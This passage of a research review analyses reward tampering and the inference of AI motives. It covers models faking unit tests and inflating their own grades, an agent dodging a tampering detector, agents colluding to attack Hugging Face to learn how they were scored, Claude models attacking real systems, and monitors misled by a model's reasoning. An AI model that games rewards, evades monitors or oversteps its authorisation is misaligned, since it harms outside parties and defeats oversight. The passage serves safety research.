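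Since D is never negative, no policy can earn more than 0.75 from its needs. Discounting doesn't raise this limit, because each penalty comes before the reset that makes up for it.

Reaching the goal earns up to 1 more, with a small deduction for time. The shortest route typically takes 17 of the 640 steps allowed, so an agent that resets its needs once and then walks to the goal earns about 1.7. An agent that never reaches the goal earns at most 0.75, however often it uses the reset.

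Yet the reset cut the number of successful runs from 71 of 80 to 2. In a second task, where the agent unlocks a door to get a ball, the number fell from 20 of 20 to 0. The failures came from the reset rather than from the needs themselves. In one setting of the first task, agents succeeded in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, in all 20 when they also had needs, and in 1 of 20 when they could reset those needs.

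The failed agents' choices stayed close to random, and they did not simply press the reset over and over. Depending on the setting, they used the reset on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, compared with 14 per cent for a random agent. They picked up the key in most episodes but seldom opened the door. "Wireheading" therefore overstates what they did. Metoyer more cautiously says that the agents failed to learn the task, while their use of the reset adjusted to how fast the needs grew.

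Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that an almost random agent with a reset already collects nearly all of the 0.75, so that small changes in when it resets outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training records fit this account. Agents reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, but most never learned the task. Only 7 runs reached a success rate of 10 per cent or more and then lost at least half of it.

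With a penalty of 0.01 for each reset, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that at 0.1 most agents would keep using the reset and only 3 would succeed.

Metoyer registered such predictions before training, but worked out the 0.75 limit and compared it with routes to the goal only after the experiments had ended. The timing does not affect the proof, which is more general than the comparison. The comparison covers only a sample of layouts and assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only a small area in front of them. Metoyer's preregistered calculation for a smaller, simpler grid also showed that the best policy resets its needs once or twice and still reaches the goal. The resets add less than 0.05 to what the policy would earn without them.

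A more capable learner might therefore have no trouble with this reward. Metoyer used one learning algorithm with almost the same settings throughout and did not vary the setting that encourages random exploration. That setting could matter a lot for agents that stayed nearly random.

### Models that grade their own work

Metoyer's reset gives a high reward only once. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, analyze tampering that gives a high reward every time. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one action is always available and always produces an observed reward of 1, and that honest work produces at most r < 1 on average. An agent that tampers at every step earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works honestly for one step and then tampers earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 − r less. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.2,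 the totals are 10 and 9.2. The best policy is therefore to tamper at every step, whatever the discount.

To test this, Africa and Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. They compared three arrangements. The table shows how far the average grade exceeded the average accuracy on summaries.

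| Arrangement | Source of the reward | Grade minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | External score | No grade given |
| Honest | External score; the model also grades itself, but the grade has no effect | 0.55 |
| Self-grade | The model's own grade | 0.92 |

With self-grading, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control arrangement, both were about 0.20. Accuracy was measured by overlap with a reference summary, and a decent summary can share few words with the reference, so the honest models' grade inflation of 0.55 may partly reflect a harsh scale. But the honest and self-grading models had the same prompts, so the 0.37 difference in their inflation comes from letting the grade set the reward. On sentiment, where the right answer is clear, self-grading inflated grades by only about 0.20, and the honest models' grades were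 not inflated.

The self-grade reward is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so it neither encourages nor discourages doing the task. Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat accuracy and inflated grades as additive sources of reward. But accuracy added no reward here, so Mistral probably kept an ability it already had.

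These models were prompted for a grade, so they only had to learn that higher grades brought more reward, not discover a way to tamper with it. Africa and Ting found that removing the link between grade and reward eliminated much of the grade inflation. They warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because it might inflate its grades to influence whether its developers deploy it.

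A model can also determine its own reward without grading its answers. Some researchers reward an answer for matching the majority of the model's other answers to the same question, since agreement is often a sign of correctness. A model that always gives the same answer gets full reward even if that answer is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward makes a model settle on the answer it was already most likely to give. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), prolonged training led to a sudden jump in this reward and a collapse in accuracy on new problems.

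*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a small Qwen model answered 0 to quite different science questions. When asked how much sugar a solution needed, it worked out the correct 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. The majority reward was at its maximum, so a better optimiser would not have fixed this.

### Tests that a model can rewrite

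In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) had two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, write solutions to programming problems. The models earned a reward of 0.5 if their code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. They could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, but nobody prompted them to.

A correct solution earns a reward of 3.5, and so does a wrong one with fake tests. A model that solves 10 per cent of the problems and always writes code that compiles can expect 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 from honest work. Tampering therefore increases the expected reward of a weak programmer but not of a perfect one.

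Both models went through the same three phases in each of five runs:

- For about the first 10 training steps, they often rewrote the tests, but included real checks that their own solutions then failed.
- Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with statements that simply printed a message, and tampering soon dominated.

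Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to tampering because honest reward was scarce. When they gave the models easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, still went back to tampering. They also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner tampering returned in both models.

This is good evidence that the relative reward for honest work matters. The effect of greater ability is harder to predict. An agent that programs better would have less to gain from fake tests on these problems, but it would also write better fakes on its first attempt, and its developers would presumably give it harder problems.

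Wu and Tang also looked for signs of tampering in the models' internal activity. They took pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and used the average difference in activity as a "shortcut" direction. Activity along this direction separated tampering from other outputs almost perfectly, while directions for wordiness, formality and code style did little better than chance. The result suggests a way to detect tampering, but it does not show whether the model was pursuing reward or had just learned a habit that training rewarded.

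### Reward stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an older experiment, removed the secure reward channel. Its agent collects apples in a simulated 3D world, where the reward is stored as the distance between two blocks. The agent reads its reward from the blocks, but it can also push, carry or throw them. The researchers know both the value the program wrote and the value the agent read, so they can measure tampering as the difference.

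In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents in this world. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
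| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. It was not told that the blocks held its reward, so it had to learn this by moving them. Tampering was also the best policy under the reward it observed, because moving a block could add far more than all the apples were worth. Even the agent with a secure channel disturbed the blocks in 6 per cent of episodes, presumably by accident, so that rate is the natural baseline.

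The penalty relied on a neural network that Uesato and colleagues had trained to recognise tampering. The network caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained with the penalty evaded detection by moving the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

The approval agents instead receive a supervisor's rating of each action, which takes the action's long-term consequences into account, and pick the action with the highest expected rating. An approval agent has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks, but it will move them if it happens to be next to them.

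Decoupling also removes this incentive to tamper. The agent chooses two actions independently, carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. An agent that asks about the action it has just taken sees 1 for work and 10 for tampering. A decoupled agent that tampers half the time receives an extra 5 on average whichever action it asks about, so its average ratings are 6 for work and 5 for tampering, and work still rates 1 higher.

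Uesato and colleagues prove that decoupling gives the right incentives as long as tampering shifts all ratings equally. If tampering raised only its own ratings, the decoupled agent would see a rating of 1 for work and 5 for tampering. They acknowledge that the assumption is too strong for many real situations. For example, it fails if an agent persuades its supervisor that tampering is good. Their supervisor was also a network that had learned from the true reward, whereas a person would have to judge the consequences of actions the agent had not taken.

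One comparison shows that changing the learning rule can change how often an agent tampers, even when the supervisor's ratings stay the same. In a version based on Q-learning, the agent asks about some actions more often than others, and a correction to the learning rule compensates for this. The agent tampered in 12 per cent of episodes with the correction and 19 per cent without it.

### Language models in gridworlds

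Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small safety tests, for agents that read and write text. In one test, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket that makes them all look watered. The observed reward depends on how the tomatoes look, while a hidden reward measures how many really have water.

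Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 in observed reward and 3.4 in hidden reward. GPT-4.1-mini and one version of Qwen3 showed the same pattern, while another version of Qwen3 scored 5.0 on both. The gap between the two rewards indicates that some models used the bucket, but it doesn't show why they did. The models' prompts showed the grid and the available actions without mentioning tomatoes, rewards or a goal. In a different test, a Qwen3 model got an excellent safety score because it didn't avoid a tile that switched it off, but it had mistaken the tile for something to collect. A similar mistake could lead a model to the bucket.

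Çağatan and Zhao did not train models on the tomato test, so their training results concern other ways of exploiting a reward. In a boat race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. After training, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped on and off a single arrow, earning an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration, arguing that the models were competent enough to find some reward at once and repeated what earned it before they had tried completing laps.

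A simpler explanation may be that a model that had tried both laps and the loop would have had little reason to prefer laps, because the two earned nearly the same observed reward. A larger, untrained Qwen3 model that did complete laps averaged 24 in observed reward and 48 in hidden reward.

Their island test is a clearer case of a learner failing under a correct reward. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal or falls into the water, and it gains far more than that for reaching the goal. Most trained models headed for the water because they lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering. One run with the largest model learned to reach the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum.

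### What the agents had to discover

The experiments differ in what the best policy does and in how easily the agent can come across the exploit.

| Experiment | Best policy under the observed reward | How the agent meets the exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs with a reset | Resets once or twice and does the task | One of seven actions, so random choices find it at once |
| Self-grading | Always gives the top grade; the answer doesn't matter | The prompt asks for a grade |
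| Programming tests | Fakes the tests whenever it can't solve the problem | Unprompted, but both models tried it from the first step |
| Reward in blocks | Moves the blocks and neglects the apples | By handling objects in the room |
| Tomatoes | Uses the bucket | By moving around the grid |

When the best policy is to tamper, greater ability does not by itself prevent tampering, since a better optimiser gets closer to that policy. Kumar and colleagues add that capable agents may also find exploits more easily. A robot that controls its own joints may need a long and unlikely series of movements to reach the blocks, but an agent that issues instructions such as "tidy the room" could move them with a single action. When the best policy is to do the task, as with the reset, greater ability should help.

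Most of these agents came across the exploit during training, as did the agent that learned to push the word in the rocks-and-diamonds test, and reward then strengthened whatever had led to it. These results are consistent with Turner's view that an agent may decline to try a source of reward it has never used. They also do not confirm the box-and-camera argument, in which an agent infers from its model of the world that tampering would increase its reward.

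*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, by Denison and colleagues (2024), comes closer to testing this. According to Metoyer, it found that language models trained on tasks with exploitable rewards can go on to tamper with their own reward. However, training had already rewarded these models for other exploits, and they carried that tendency over to tampering. A stricter test would reward only honest work and block every way of altering the reward during training, then open one and tell the agent about it. If the agent used it before being rewarded for doing so, past reinforcement of tampering could not be the reason.

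## What the conduct of frontier models shows about their objectives

In the experiments so far, researchers chose what the agents trained on and how the agents could alter the reward. People who study frontier models, the most capable systems of the leading AI companies, usually have less information. They have to infer a model's objective from what it does and what it writes while it works, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's objective.

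### Motives that fit the same training record

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from what training rewards. They attribute a model's decisions to "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that, as in Turner's account, training strengthens when they lead to reward. They call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that the model predicts will lead to some result X. To predict whether training will strengthen a motivation, they draw a causal graph from the model's actions, through reward, to the pattern's influence after deployment. They then ask whether pursuing X would increase that influence.

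Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model. Suppose one of ten tests is faulty, so that correct code fails it, and the developers later credibly offer the agent high reward for doing something harmful. Mallen and Shlegeris call such an offer an honest test.

| Motive | Tests passed in training | Response to the offer |
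| --- | --- | --- |
| The intended goal: write correct code | 9 | Declines |
| A high score | 10 | Accepts |
| A further goal that requires being deployed | 10 | Declines, to avoid discovery |
| A mixture of habits, such as writing correct code but satisfying any test that fails | 10 | Depends on the habits |

A model with the third motive is a schemer. For example, it might want to make as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and earn reward now because deployment would give it more power to do so. The model that wants a high score belongs to a wider class of "fitness-seekers", which want reward or something else closely tied to being selected. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that involves no unnecessary reasoning about means, and that its plausibility makes the other kinds of fitness-seeking plausible too.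 Cohen and Turner's dispute over whether trained agents seek reward therefore covers only two of the possible motives.

Whenever the reward is flawed, pursuing the intended goal earns less reward than pursuing its rivals. Training may still produce the intended goal, because training is never complete and a model that never tries an exploit is never rewarded for it. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to Bayes' rule, with reward corresponding to the data and inductive bias to the prior. Among the biases they list, pretraining on human text may favour the intended goal, the large number of possible long-term goals favours scheming, and a pressure towards quick reasoning favours habits. They don't quantify these biases, so their account provides a list of candidates and reasons to take each seriously, but no probabilities.

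The list can also fit any behaviour. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner, we can always say that a model wanted to do exactly what it did. Mallen and Shlegeris accept this because it lets them describe rote habits and long-term goals in the same terms. The choice between motives matters because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, points out, identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. The follow-up also concedes that the selection model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

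### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large cybersecurity evaluation with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a secret piece of data by exploiting one particular flaw in a program, and was told that any other method would count as a failure. By its creators' estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the benchmark's programs cannot be exploited in the required way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

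METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Part of the evidence is that, within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret data for any task. But they had read a paper about the benchmark, and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had got the data by a route other than the intended one. They therefore had a reason to find out more about the scorer if they wanted to pass, but not if they only wanted the answer.

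The rest of the evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. METR had an AI system classify the motives of the 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other agents' work, and 21 in helping other agents. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose understanding the scorer for around 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent.

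METR did not carefully check these classifications, and it believes the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want a record of earlier work to learn about scoring. It also says its AI analysts were often unreliable and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they read about. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5 per cent of the agents involved. Nearly all the other agents were copies of an internal research model that the investigators could not query, so they could not rerun it in the same situation with one detail changed.

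The agents' interest in the scorer fits several objectives. The most obvious is a high score, or more exactly the score they expected. OpenAI had not set up a check of the transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the data it had. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a reader pointed out that the benchmark's published code does include such a check, so the agents' mistake in expecting one was reasonable.

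A desire for a high score on their own task does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, to gather information for the others. Several of these reasoned that they had little to lose, because they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the data too early. Other agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own task. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have helped each other out of habit. Habit would also explain why agents that were already using a hijacked system dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner when one of them objected that this would be social engineering.

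The intended goal explains the agents' conduct poorly, because they often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that had concluded that it was part of the task. There is also little sign of a further goal. The agents put great effort into deceiving the automated scorer but seldom wrote about hiding from people, and a model that wanted above all to be deployed would have had good reason to avoid such a conspicuous attack. That they seldom wrote about hiding from people is limited evidence, however, because a model hiding its aims from people might not write them down. A mixture of habits that gave great weight to passing the evaluation seems to explain the conduct best, but the record does not rule out that most of the agents simply wanted a high score.

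### A false belief or a wrong objective

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had explained that the models appeared to believe their targets were part of the simulation. In the September assessment, it withdrew that explanation because the explanation was based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

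A little arithmetic shows why the explanation was hard to establish. Suppose a model values finishing its task at 1, and the only way to finish would do harm if the target is real. Let p be the probability it gives to the target being real, and c the cost it attaches to the harm. It goes ahead if

1 − pc > 0

Suppose one model gives the harm a high weight (c = 20) but puts the probability that the target is real at only 2 per cent (p = 0.02), while another is 90 per cent sure the target is real but gives the harm little weight (c = 0.5). The first gets 0.6 and the second 0.55, so both go ahead. The first has a false belief about the state of the world, and the second has a wrong objective. As with the commuter and the bridge, watching the same choice again would not distinguish them. Giving them better evidence that the target is real would, because the first model stops once p passes 0.05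 and the second goes ahead however high p is.

Anthropic's researchers ran tests of this kind by returning to points in the transcripts, editing the evidence the model saw, and letting it continue many times. At the point where Claude Mythos 5 was about to commit to a harmful plan, they added signs that the target was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model went ahead with the plan about 45 per cent of the time, with or without the added signs.

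That looks like the model with c = 0.5. But when the researchers added a line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model never took the original route, although in 22 per cent of cases it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A model with c = 1.05 would behave like this, because it stops only when p passes 0.95. So would a model that gave more weight to the harm but still assigned a high probability to the target being simulated, since we cannot infer p from its writing that something "may be real". The experiment rules out complete indifference to harm but is consistent with a range of combinations of belief and concern.

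Claude Opus 4.7 had a different false belief. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It engaged with the company's system in about 69 per cent of continuations, and adding a record of a long-established business made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23 per cent, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero. The model's conduct therefore depended on what it believed was authorised, but it questioned its authority in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that it had none. If it had cared more about permission, it would presumably have considered this without being asked.

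The third model, an internal research model, broke off its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When the researchers reran it from the same point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original transcript alone is weak evidence of concern for outsiders. It always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real. In another test, they told it that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, and it always did so within four turns of its original target going down. It seems to have had little inclination to attack anyone, but a strong tendency to keep working on a task it had no way to leave.

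The formula treats p and c as separate, which may be too generous to the models. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its steps. If the drive to finish a task lowers the probability a model gives to inconvenient facts, then the objective partly causes the false belief. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found an effect it calls momentum. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it was the latest thing the model had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when it came three turns earlier, a difference that no fixed values of p and c would produce.

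Training may also put an error in either a model's objective or its beliefs. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a well-meaning model that loses reward because it will not write a fake answer to satisfy a faulty test. Training might teach it to want fake answers, or to believe that its developers want them. It would behave the same way in both cases until someone convinced it that its developers did not want fake answers.

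### Recovering the objective from outputs

A more direct approach is to apply inverse reinforcement learning to the model itself. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs. They paired toxic outputs from before the training with clean ones from after it, and fitted a linear function of the original model's internal activity that scored the clean outputs higher.

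The reward recovered from the smaller model correctly classified 84 per cent of test sentences as toxic or clean, and the reward recovered from the larger model correctly classified 89 per cent. New models trained on these rewards were about as free of toxicity as models trained on the original reward. But the recovered rewards classified sentences slightly better than the original did, so they cannot be the same function as the original.

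The scores are ambiguous too. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the reward for the smaller model. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly punished toxic text while others mainly rewarded clean text. The fitting method uses only the difference between two scores, so it cannot determine a constant added to all of them. That constant would matter for a model that could decline to answer. The average score was 11.06 for clean sentences and 1.07 for toxic ones for the smaller model, and 7.10 and −18.63 for the larger model. If silence scored 0, the smaller model's reward would rank a typical toxic answer above silence, and the larger model's would rank it below.

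Joselowitz and colleagues consider the ambiguity a strength, because developers can pick the version that suits them. That is reasonable if the goal is to train the next model, but it doesn't help determine what this one is pursuing. The researchers had also sorted the examples by toxicity beforehand, so the method didn't need to identify what the training targeted. Even a perfect copy of the training reward may differ from the model's own objective. For example, the CoinRun agent was rewarded for coins but ran to the end of the level.

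### Translating internal activity into text

Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, mainly with a natural language autoencoder, which describes the activity at a given point in a paragraph of text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19 per cent), the autoencoder's description indicated that the surroundings were real, although nothing in the nearby text raised that possibility. A second tool measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a given word. It found slightly more activity linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" where the model called its surroundings simulated than in comparable passages.

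These results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic regards them as inconclusive, because the first tool can produce made-up content and the second gives only a score for a single word. Some translations described the model as building a justification for continuing. That could reflect a hidden motive or just summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated. The researchers generally trusted the translations less than the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, mainly because they had less experience interpreting the translations.

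Even a perfect translation of "this is real" would tell us only about p. To learn about c, researchers would have to find whatever represents the model's aims, if anything does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that this is possible. It contrasts researchers who attribute goals to a system when this helps predict its behaviour with those who assume that goals correspond to distinct internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If so, the table of motives may have no single correct row. Researchers can still test the rows' different predictions about what a model will do when offered a reward for causing harm, without deciding what a goal is.

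### Selection and awareness of being tested

Developers use such tests to decide which models to release, and this selection affects what a pass shows about a model's goal. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 60 have the intended goal, 30 want a high score and 10 are schemers. A test that fails all the score-seekers and no other models leaves 70. The proportion with the intended goal rises from 60 to 86 per cent, but the proportion of schemers also rises, from 10 to 14 per cent. Schemers might also fail if they are bad at telling a test from a real opportunity. If developers keep adjusting the training until a model passes, they may instead produce a drive to behave well in tests, or a better ability to recognise them. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

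Anthropic describes a choice of this kind between two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on tasks that rewarded respecting limits, such as impossible tasks where the right response was to give up. The other scored slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The tests had missed an important difference between the versions, and Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the extra practice was a mistake.

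Tests built after the incidents are also hard to interpret, because models may recognise them as simulations. Anthropic simulated a similar exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. The original incidents show that Mythos 5 could not reliably tell simulations from real situations, or did not try, so a tendency to misbehave only when it believes a situation is fake could still cause real harm. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Tests could also understate harmful behaviour, since a model that recognises a test may behave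 better than it otherwise would.

Written reasoning can also mislead anyone who relies on it. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. By contrast, the monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm.

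Comparing models with different training gives firmer evidence of where a motive comes from. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face and ran it on eight of its production models. None of them carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38 per cent of runs. This supports the view that rewarding exploits in training makes such attacks more likely. The production models' results are harder to interpret, because a model could have held back either because it wouldn't attack a real company or because it had recognised the test.
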